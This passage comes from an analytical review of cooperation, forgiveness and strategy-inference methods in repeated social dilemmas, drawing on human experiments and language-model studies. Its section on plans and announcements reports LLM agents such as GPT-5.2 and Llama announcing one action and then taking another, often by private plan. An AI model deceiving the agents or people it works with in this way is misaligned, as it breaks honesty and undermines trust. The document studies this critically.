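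Fudenberg and colleagues measured forgiveness among players who had opened with cooperation, had cooperated in some round while the partner defected, and had defected in the latest round. They counted how often these players cooperated in the next round. In Alternation, A is in this position after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 and cooperates every time, so A scores 100 per cent on this measure and 0 per cent on the usual one. Recovery has a usual forgiveness rate of 20 per cent, but this measure can't be applied to it because neither player opened with cooperation.

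### When a defection may be a mistake

Outside the laboratory, people often can't tell whether someone meant to let them down. To study this, Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. A player who cooperated gave up some of their own payoff to give their partner between 1.5 and 4 times as much. After each round, the match continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

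The ranges below cover treatments in which cooperation can be an equilibrium. The figures for games without errors come from a control group in the same study and from two earlier experiments.

| | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 18–33% | 6–28% |

People were much more lenient when a defection could be a mistake. The evidence on forgiveness is weaker because the two ranges overlap. The earlier experiments also differed in payoffs and match lengths, so errors may not explain the whole difference in either row.

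Many players said that they gave a partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and punished only after two or three. A calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a player is 90 per cent sure that the partner intends to cooperate and otherwise expects the partner to intend defection. A cooperative partner appears to defect with probability 1/8, and an uncooperative one with probability 7/8. After one defection, the chance that the partner is cooperative is

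(0.9 × 1/8) / (0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 7/8) = 0.56.

A single defection is therefore still more likely to be a mistake than deliberate. After two in a row, the chance that both were mistakes falls to about 16 per cent, assuming that the partner's intention stays the same.

An overall cooperation rate may not reveal such leniency. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, people cooperated 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent with an error probability of 1/16, and 59 per cent with an error probability of 1/8. A cooperation rate based only on the previous round's moves also doesn't capture everything players respond to. The researchers estimated that 65 per cent of players used strategies that depended on earlier rounds as well when errors were possible, compared with 28 per cent when they were not.

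FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful. The criterion for success was a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. This supports the effect tested but doesn't confirm each percentage above.

Errors also distort the rates themselves. If a player intends to cooperate with probability p in some situation, and each move goes wrong with probability e, an observer sees cooperation with probability

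p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p).

At e = 1/8, the expected betrayal rate of a player who never intends to betray is 12.5 per cent, and so is the expected forgiveness rate of a player who never intends to forgive. Two players who intend to cooperate throughout an eight-round match have only a 12 per cent chance of finishing it without a visible defection.

A researcher who knows the error probability, e, can calculate the intended rate as (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). If e is 12.5 per cent, an observed forgiveness rate of 20 per cent implies an intended rate of 10 per cent. Fudenberg and colleagues didn't need this correction because their software recorded intended moves. In most real settings, nobody knows the error probability or has a record of intentions.

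### Conditional rates for 25 language models

Affonso computed conditional rates for 25 language models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, most for ten rounds, with actions labelled by neutral letters. They knew the number of rounds in advance. Their scores in coordination games were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites an average of about 37 per cent for people who play the prisoner's dilemma once.

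The paper's overview figure presents 1.5 and 71.5 per cent as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to the note under the full table, both rates pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a game about a shared resource, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about going to a crowded bar. The conditional rates pool the same games.

| Model | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
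|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

All figures are percentages of cooperative choices. Most models in the table respond strongly to the other player's last move. GPT-5 Nano hardly responds and defects in nearly every round.

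Pooling results across games can make a model seem to respond to its partner's moves when it doesn't do so in any single game. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22 per cent after defection, and Affonso calls it an "anti-reciprocator" that rewards defection. But suppose a model ignores the other player and cooperates 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another. If its partners cooperate in 80 of 100 rounds in the first game and 20 of 100 in the second, the pooled rates are 14 per cent after cooperation and 26 per cent after defection. In the bar game, it can also be sensible to do the opposite of what others did last time, since going out is worthwhile only when the bar isn't crowded. Separate rates for each game would show whether the label is right.

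#### Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders

Affonso uses the conditional rates to sort models into types. "Strict reciprocators" and "grudge-holders" both cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, but strict reciprocators cooperate less than 10 per cent of the time after defection, and grudge-holders less than 3 per cent. The paper classes Claude Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder. GPT-4.1's forgiveness rate of 1.5 per cent makes it a grudge-holder under these rules, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator instead.

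The two types differ by only a few choices. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about 5 of the 181 rounds after a defection, and a sixth would have put it above 3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of 179. Even if these rounds were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 1 to 6 per cent for Gemini and from 2 to 9 per cent for Claude. They are not independent, because a single ten-round match against an opponent that always defects contributes nine of them.

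Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but the forgiveness rate can't distinguish these strategies because it is zero for both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look at what a model does after a partner defects and then cooperates again.

Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round, which partly explains its lower rate of cooperation after cooperation, 77.5 per cent, and makes that rate weaker evidence of grim trigger. If the 368 rounds that followed cooperation were spread evenly over the match, about 41 were last rounds, and excluding them raises the rate to about 87 per cent.

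#### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 per cent in round 9 to zero in round 10, the announced final round. GPT-4.1's fell from 47 to 1.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 57 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were close to it. In the abstract, Affonso says that Anthropic's frontier models in general kept cooperating, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61 to 32 per cent. In similar experiments, 10 to 20 per cent of people typically cooperate in the last round.

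Affonso suggests that the persistent Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not reason backwards from the end. The moves fit both explanations, as well as a simpler rule of copying the opponent's previous move in every round, including the final one. At its average conditional rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in round 10 if 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. If it is following this rule, it would still defect against most opponents who had just defected, rather than cooperate with everyone to the end.

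#### Opponents and model generations

Affonso had sixteen mostly cheaper models play each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, so the data don't show how they would behave towards each other.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated 40 per cent of the time, about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's frontier models, and Affonso suggests that more capable models cooperate more. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in 50 per cent of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6's opponents, so some of the gap may reflect how the opponents played.

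Conditional rates allow a rough adjustment for differences in how cooperative the opponents were. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5.1 per cent after its opponent defected. At those rates, with opponents as cooperative as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after round 1 (0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1), instead of 37 per cent. Opus cooperated 68 per cent of the time in those rounds. The adjustment removes almost half of the gap, but it may go too far, since a model's own cooperation can also make its opponents more cooperative.

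Comparisons among the cheaper models are more reliable because the experiments on them used the same design. Across generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5 (2.5) and 56.8 (3).

Defection rose from about 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 94 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, a little less than double. Affonso warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the factor of 33 compares the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

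The larger OpenAI models show no steady decline, at 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 23.0 for GPT-5.3 and 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Because models from the same company can differ this much, the paper's claim that the developer is the main predictor of cooperation fits Anthropic's frontier models much better than OpenAI's or Google's.

Affonso reports a total of 51,906 trials, but also gives 54,560 for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, which add up to about 57,900. The table of trials for each model sums to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper models and 3,937 for the frontier ones, so the larger figure may count planned trials rather than completed ones. A supplementary note also gives 7 to 20 ten-round cooperation matches per model, while the results table lists 56 to 616. Only the table's figures agree with the stated total of 7,668.

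### Intentions behind the same moves

A last-round defection may be planned in advance or decided on the spot. Affonso looked for evidence of this in the text that models wrote before choosing. Google's Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" up to round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. Affonso links this pattern to a known theory in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. But a model that cooperated sincerely and first thought about the ending in round 10 could produce the same pattern. Text from early rounds that mentioned a plan to defect at the end would be better evidence of planning.

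Kindness and self-interest can also lead to the same moves. In the experiment with errors, a player might let a defection pass out of generosity or because it was the best way to keep a profitable partnership going. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore asked their players to divide money with a stranger who had no say, and surveyed their attitudes. They concluded that leniency and forgiveness in the repeated game were mostly strategic.

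In Collapse, both players defect for the first time in round 6. They might have agreed to stop cooperating, each might have tried to exploit the other, or each might have feared that the other was about to defect. Because the players move simultaneously, a reader can't tell from the sequence of moves which of them, if either, was to blame.

### Plans, announcements and trust scores

Researchers can learn more by asking players what they intend before they move. Shi, Zhang and colleagues did this in *When Agents Lie* (2026), with groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. The agents played six games for ten rounds each, with 20 trials of every combination of game and group.

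An agent breaks a commitment when its action differs from its announcement. The break counts as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the private plan:

premeditation rate = premeditated breaks / all breaks.

In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one gains $6.80. In the results below, all five agents in each group ran on the same model.

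| Model | Announcements broken | Mean payoff | Mean trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% | $2.99 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | $2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | $2.00 | 2.58 |

Llama and GPT agents broke their word almost equally often. The GPT agents always ordered the expensive dish, usually after announcing the cheap one. The Llama agents usually did the reverse, so they cooperated nearly all the time but almost never did what they had said. They gave each other the lowest trust scores of the three groups, although their moves alone would suggest a high level of trust.

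Most of the broken announcements in these Llama and GPT groups were premeditated. The main exception in the study was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody loses unless one player accepts a lower payoff. Only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in that game were premeditated.

The plans are weaker evidence of intention than the word "premeditated" suggests. They are generated text, as Shi and colleagues point out, and may not reflect the process that produced the action. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The final prompt included the plan, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it.

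How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game, ranging from 0 to 62 per cent for Claude, 15 to 97 for GPT and 10 to 99 for Llama. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6 per cent "for the same model", but that range combines Claude's lowest rate with Llama's highest.

Trust scores can rise without any cooperation. When Claude and GPT agents played the diner's dilemma together, nearly all of them ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned $2.00. At first, about 90 per cent announced the cheap dish. According to Shi and colleagues, by the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish truthfully, and trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. The top of the scale stood for an agent that "reliably follows through", so a high score meant that an agent was predictable and not that it treated the others well. (The change can't have been complete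 in every group. Where one Claude agent announced first among four GPT agents, the GPT agents had a deception rate of 66 per cent over the whole match.)

Llama agents did badly in mixed groups. A Llama agent that announced first in a group with four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treated announcements as commitments and ordered cheaply when the others promised to, while the others did not treat them as binding.

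We can check this explanation against the payoffs. If the other four agents always order the expensive dish, the Llama agent's average payoff is 2 − 3.8f, where f is the share of rounds in which it orders the cheap one. Under that assumption, its actual payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds among GPT agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents. The other agents' payoffs should average 2 + 1.2f, and solving for f from their actual payoffs gives the same two percentages.

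The deception rates in those groups were 79 per cent for the GPT agents and 14 per cent for the Claude agents. Since both ordered the expensive dish nearly every time, these rates are roughly how often they promised to order the cheap one. The Llama agent therefore ordered the cheap dish more often in the Claude group, where the other agents promised to do so less often. A round-by-round analysis might still show that Llama responded to promises, but the averages give little reason to think it lost because it trusted the other agents.

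## Inferring the strategies behind an average

If two players cooperate in every round of a match, each has a cooperation rate of 100 per cent. Either might be playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because all three prescribe cooperation as long as nobody defects. An observer can distinguish these strategies only after a defection, which one of the players may make or an experimenter may introduce.

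The table shows how six strategies respond to an opponent programmed to defect only in round 3. After a defection, the two-round trigger defects twice and then cooperates again.

| Strategy | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C |
| Two-round trigger | C C C D D C |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C C D D D |

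Two pairs of strategies still can't be told apart. Always cooperate and tit-for-two-tats both keep cooperating after the defection, while grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both keep defecting. A second defection in round 4 would separate both pairs, but tit-for-tat and the two-round trigger would then make identical moves.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. This looks like grim trigger, although the same moves also fit win-stay, lose-shift. When told in the prompt that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 would return to cooperation.

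The 13 programmed opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* follow the same rules against every model, which makes comparisons fairer, but some reveal little about strategy. An opponent that always cooperates, or plays tit-for-tat, never defects against a player who doesn't defect first. An opponent that always defects exposes unconditional cooperators, but it can't be used to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both cooperate once and then defect in every later round. A random opponent is more useful because it sometimes defects and then returns to cooperation.

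### Memory-one strategies

A memory-one strategy depends only on the outcome of the last round. There are four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe it, together with a fifth for the opening move. In the notation below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the other player's. For example, p(CD) is the chance of cooperating after the player cooperated and the other defected. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, list these well-known cases:

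| Strategy | Opening | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | small | 1 | small |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The forgiveness rate is an average of p(CD) and p(DD), weighted by how often each outcome occurred. It therefore cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which differ only in p(DC). For win-stay, lose-shift, p(CD) is 0 and p(DD) is 1, so the rate can take almost any value, depending on the weights.

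Some strategies, such as tit-for-two-tats, need a longer memory. Describing any strategy that depends on the last two rounds takes 21 probabilities: one for round 1, four for round 2 and 16 for later rounds.

### Asking models what they would do

Researchers can measure these probabilities in language models without waiting for a defection. Pal and colleagues described a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 to five models, told them what both players had supposedly done in the previous round, and asked for the next move. They asked 50 times about each of the four outcomes and 50 times about the opening move. The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative.

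| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Claude's answers match Forgiver and GPT-4o's match grim trigger. Llama's resemble generous tit-for-tat with a high level of generosity, and Gemini's and GPT-5's fall between named strategies. Yet all five models always cooperate after mutual cooperation. When Pal and colleagues had the models play each other and themselves in matches of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round, so their average cooperation rates were identical even though their strategies differed.

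The differences would matter after a mistake. Suppose two copies of a model are cooperating, one defects by accident, and both then follow the probabilities in the table. Two Claudes would take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do, and two GPT-4os would defect forever. The other models would eventually return to mutual cooperation, after an average of about three rounds for GPT-5, four for Llama and nine or ten for Gemini, counting the round with the accident.

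Knowing the whole strategy also makes it possible to check whether it forms a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. All five strategies do in an endless match, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's do if each round has a 1 per cent chance of being the last.

Claude failed to account for how the chance of an early end changes the payoffs against Forgiver. Forgiver defects after being exploited and cooperates after mutual defection, so a player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. In an endless match, that averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any chance of an early end favours the defector. At a continuation probability of 0.5, always defecting against Forgiver earns an average of 3.67 per round, yet Claude still gave exactly the same answers.

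Other models did adapt. As the continuation probability fell from 0.99 to 0.5, Gemini's cooperative openings dropped from 49 to 10 out of 50, and GPT-5's cooperation after exploiting its partner dropped from 43 to 9. Llama played almost pure grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping, even 1 per cent.

In another set of tests, Pal and colleagues raised the gain from defecting in steps from 0 to 10 points, with mutual cooperation always earning 10. GPT-5 mostly became less cooperative as the gain rose, as theory predicts. Llama's cooperation after being exploited fell from 50 out of 50 to 5 out of 50 at a gain of 5 points, then rose to 47 at a gain of 10, where mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation.

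Adding a single sentence could also change a strategy. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" turned all five models into near-constant defectors, and "Be a saint" turned four of them into unconditional cooperators. "Play like a pro" moved Claude close to win-stay, lose-shift and Llama to grim trigger. This last change would not show in the average of a match between two copies of either model, since both models still opened with cooperation and continued it.

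There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. The researchers chose settings that make the models' outputs nearly deterministic, so the 50 answers to a question may vary less than they would in ordinary use. And the ten-round matches, which could have shown whether the models follow their stated strategies, tested only the opening move and p(CC), because no model defected except GPT-5, which did so in round 10 when the models knew it was the last. The other three probabilities are answers to hypothetical questions. Pal and colleagues also used them to calculate the results of 15 tournaments, in which Claude's strategy came first 12 times. Those results hold only if the models would play as they answered.

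### Strategy frequency estimation

With people, researchers usually have only the moves from real matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced a way of estimating strategies from such records in their 2011 experiment, and it has become the standard one. It estimates what share of a group uses each strategy, in four steps:

1. The researcher lists candidate strategies, such as always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.
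2. The researcher assumes that players sometimes depart from their strategy by mistake, with a probability γ in each round.
3. For every player and every candidate, the researcher counts the rounds in which the player's move agrees with the strategy and those in which it doesn't. If player i's moves agree with strategy k in a rounds and disagree in b rounds, their likelihood under that strategy is P(i, k) = (1 − γ)^a × γ^b.
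4. A computer searches for the error rate and the shares π(k) that make the whole group's moves most likely. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

The quantity to maximise in the last step is

Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ π(k) × P(i, k) ],

where the inner sum runs over the candidate strategies and the outer sum over the players.

Take a six-round match in which the opponent defects only in round 3 and the player's moves are C C C D C C. Suppose players follow their strategy with 95 per cent accuracy, so γ is 0.05.

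| Strategy | Rounds that disagree | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | None | 0.95⁶ = 0.735 |
| Always cooperate | Round 4 | 0.95⁵ × 0.05 = 0.039 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Round 5 | 0.95⁵ × 0.05 = 0.039 |
| Grim trigger | Rounds 5 and 6 | 0.95⁴ × 0.05² = 0.002 |
| Always defect | All except round 4 | 0.95 × 0.05⁵ = 0.0000003 |

Each disagreement makes a strategy 19 times less likely (0.95/0.05). Grim trigger has two, so tit-for-tat is 19² = 361 times as likely. Win-stay, lose-shift has only one because the method compares each move with the rounds that actually came before it. Both players cooperated in round 5, so this strategy prescribes cooperation in round 6.

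If the opponent had never defected and the player had always cooperated, every strategy in the table except always defect would have a likelihood of 0.735. The likelihood ratio of tit-for-tat to grim trigger would be 1, even after a thousand such rounds.

The ratio also depends on the error rate. If players made mistakes in 16.5 per cent of rounds, the ratio in the example would fall from 361 to about 26, because a departure from grim trigger could more easily be a mistake.

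The group estimate can rest on very little evidence without showing it. Suppose 98 of 100 players cooperate throughout with partners who never defect. The other two each face a single defection in round 3. One then plays as in the example, and the other defects to the end. If the only candidates are tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the estimated shares are 50 per cent each. The 98 steady cooperators don't affect that split, because their moves are equally likely under both strategies.

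### Strategies in a human experiment

In the 2011 experiment, 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 matches each. The temptation payoff was 50 points, the punishment payoff 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The reward for mutual cooperation (R) and the continuation probability (δ) varied between sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated strategies only from matches that began after a session's first 110 rounds, when behaviour was more likely to have settled. The table gives the estimated shares in per cent.

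| Strategy | δ = 0.5, R = 32 | δ = 0.5, R = 40 | δ = 0.5, R = 48 | δ = 0.75, R = 32 | δ = 0.75, R = 40 | δ = 0.75, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 92 | 78 | 53 | 65 | 11 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 10 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

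Always defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80 per cent of the data. The split between defectors and cooperators is fairly clear because defectors can be identified in the first round, but the split among cooperative strategies is much less certain. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, the estimated share is 27 per cent for grim trigger and 33 per cent for tit-for-tat, with standard errors of 20 and 19 percentage points, so the data hardly show which of the two was more common.

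The estimates also depend on which candidate strategies are considered. As Dal Bó and Fréchette explain, there are infinitely many possible strategies but only finite data, so the strategies cannot, even in principle, be identified without restricting the candidates. Their six candidates include no lenient conditional strategy, so a player who used tit-for-two-tats would have to be counted as something else, perhaps an unconditional cooperator.

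### Early language models against random opponents

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) applied the method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. Each model played 100-round matches against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and it could see the previous ten rounds. The researchers repeated every match 100 times, scored each one from 0 to 1 for its similarity to each strategy, and averaged the scores. These scores measure resemblance and need not add up to 1, unlike the population shares in the human experiment.

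Llama 3 resembled grim trigger against every opponent. It cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time with an opponent that always cooperated, and less than 30 per cent of the time with any other. Fontana and colleagues call this exploitative, but grim trigger would produce the same jump in cooperation without ever defecting first. Against an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, a grim trigger player cooperates only until the opponent's first defection, or for about ten of the 100 rounds.

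Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled "grim trigger" against hostile opponents and "always cooperate" against those that cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time. A player with one fixed strategy from the list should resemble it against all opponents, so these models probably followed neither. A rule such as "cooperate if the other player has cooperated in most of the recent rounds" would fit the switch better. One of the 13 programmed opponents uses a rule like this, but Fontana and colleagues did not include it among their candidate strategies.

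### People playing against GPT-5.2

An experiment that began in March 2026 shows how hard it is to estimate strategies when cooperation is high. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven matches each, with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2. One couldn't communicate with it, another chatted with it before each match, and the third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played against other people and also chatted before every round.

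All figures in the table are percentages. The middle rows are the estimated shares of participants using each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, chat before match | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' cooperation rate | 49 | 84 | 85 | about 77 |
| Always defect | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 14 | 40 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
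| Grim trigger | 40 | 56 | 12 | 28 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 12 | 21 | 8 |
| Two-round trigger | 0 | 8 | 21 | 5 |
| Rounds that follow a defection in the match | 46.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 28.5 |

Chatting before a match made a large difference to cooperation, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. Yet the most common estimated strategy was grim trigger in one of those two groups and always cooperate in the other. This difference should be read with caution because only rounds after a defection can distinguish the five cooperative strategies, and the last row of the table shows that these were fewer than one in six rounds in both groups. Anwar and Georgalos therefore say that the shares describe play consistent with a strategy and don't cleanly identify the rule a person would follow after a defection.

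They nevertheless conclude that people reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The fall in tit-for-tat, from 40 per cent to zero, is statistically clear. The evidence for unconditional cooperation is weaker, because its share differs by about 26 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval of −1 to 52, which includes zero. Even with the AI, the four conditional strategies together have a larger share (54 per cent) than always cooperate. The two groups also played at different universities, and participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 seconds with a person.

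There is also little evidence of how people would respond if the AI defected first. Among participants who chatted with it every round, cooperation broke down in about 120 of 378 matches. The human defected first in 95 per cent of these, so GPT-5.2 could have defected first in about six at most. Most of the AI's defections were responses to the participant's own, and people who accept punishment for their own defection may be less patient with an unprovoked one.

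The estimates for GPT-5.2 also vary. Tit-for-tat had a share of 90 per cent without chat, 47 per cent with chat before the match and 64 per cent with chat every round. The corresponding shares for grim trigger were 8, 43 and 0 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this variation to the different histories that the model faced, since it opened with cooperation about equally often in all three groups. Another possible explanation is that the model was keeping to different agreements, since grim trigger was the rule in 10 per cent of chat statements made before a match but only 1 per cent of those made between rounds.

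People's messages were a poor guide to the estimated strategies. No message between human partners stated tit-for-tat, the strategy with the largest estimated share in that group. In the matches against the AI with chat every round, there were 108 cases where one side threatened to punish defection and the other side then defected, and punishment followed in only half of them.

### Players without a fixed strategy

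Strategy frequency estimation normally assumes that each player uses the same strategy in every match, but people often change strategies as they gain experience. In the group that played GPT-5.2 without chat, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation rose from 34 per cent in the first three matches to 52 per cent in the last three, but the estimates pool all seven matches. Restricting the analysis to late matches, as in the 2011 experiment, reduces this problem but discards data.

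A language model can change its behaviour within a match. When Llama 2 could see the full history of a match against an opponent that always defected, it switched to defection after five to ten rounds, then drifted back and cooperated fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble using long prompts and preferred the more positive option. No strategy on their list returns to cooperation in this way.

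Claude's apparent Forgiver strategy also changed when Pal and colleagues described two past rounds instead of one. After mutual cooperation, Claude defected if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Its four probabilities therefore describe how it responds when told about one past round, and they can change with a longer history. Pal and colleagues also object to inferring memory-one strategies from matches in which models see many past rounds, because the share of cooperative moves after each outcome is then an average over many different histories.

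A player with a fixed strategy can still adapt quickly. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy mid-match and found that language models responded within a few rounds, but tit-for-tat, which is a fixed strategy, would respond in one. A better test is to keep the most recent round the same and vary the earlier ones, as the two-round questions to Claude did. If the next move changes, the player is not using a memory-one strategy.

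## Mean payoff and its link to cooperation

Averaging the mean payoffs of all players in a group gives the group mean payoff. To compare games with different payoffs, researchers use the normalised payoff, which is 0 under mutual defection and 1 under mutual cooperation:

normalised payoff = (mean payoff − P)/(R − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the four invented records give these results. The last column uses the group mean.

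| Record | A's mean payoff | B's mean payoff | Group mean payoff | Normalised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Collapse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Recovery | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exploitation | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

A single player's normalised payoff can lie well outside the range from 0 to 1. In Exploitation, A's is −0.5 and B's is 2.

For other games, the payoffs from full defection and full cooperation replace P and R. In the diner's dilemma, these are $2 and $3, so the Llama agents that earned $2.99 had a normalised payoff of 0.99, and the GPT-5.2 agents that earned $2.00 had a normalised payoff of 0. The measure also helps where a strict cut-off distorts the cooperation rate. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, Llama-4-Scout's average payoff of 4.01 normalises to 0.67, with full defection at 2 and full cooperation at 5.

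### Full cooperation, the best total and the equilibrium

Full cooperation does not always give the highest total payoff. In the harsh prisoner's dilemma, where T is 7, players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points, a normalised payoff of 1.25. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2018) define cooperating as playing one's part in the outcome with the highest total payoff. By that definition, the "cooperate" action in the harsh game is mislabelled, because the total is highest when exactly one player chooses it.

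Economists often report efficiency instead, which is a group's earnings divided by what it would have earned under full cooperation. Its main weakness is that it varies with the game's multiplier even when the level of cooperation is the same. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group that contributes nothing, which has an efficiency of 0.5 if the multiplier is 2 and 0.25 if it is 4. The group's normalised payoff is 0 in both games.

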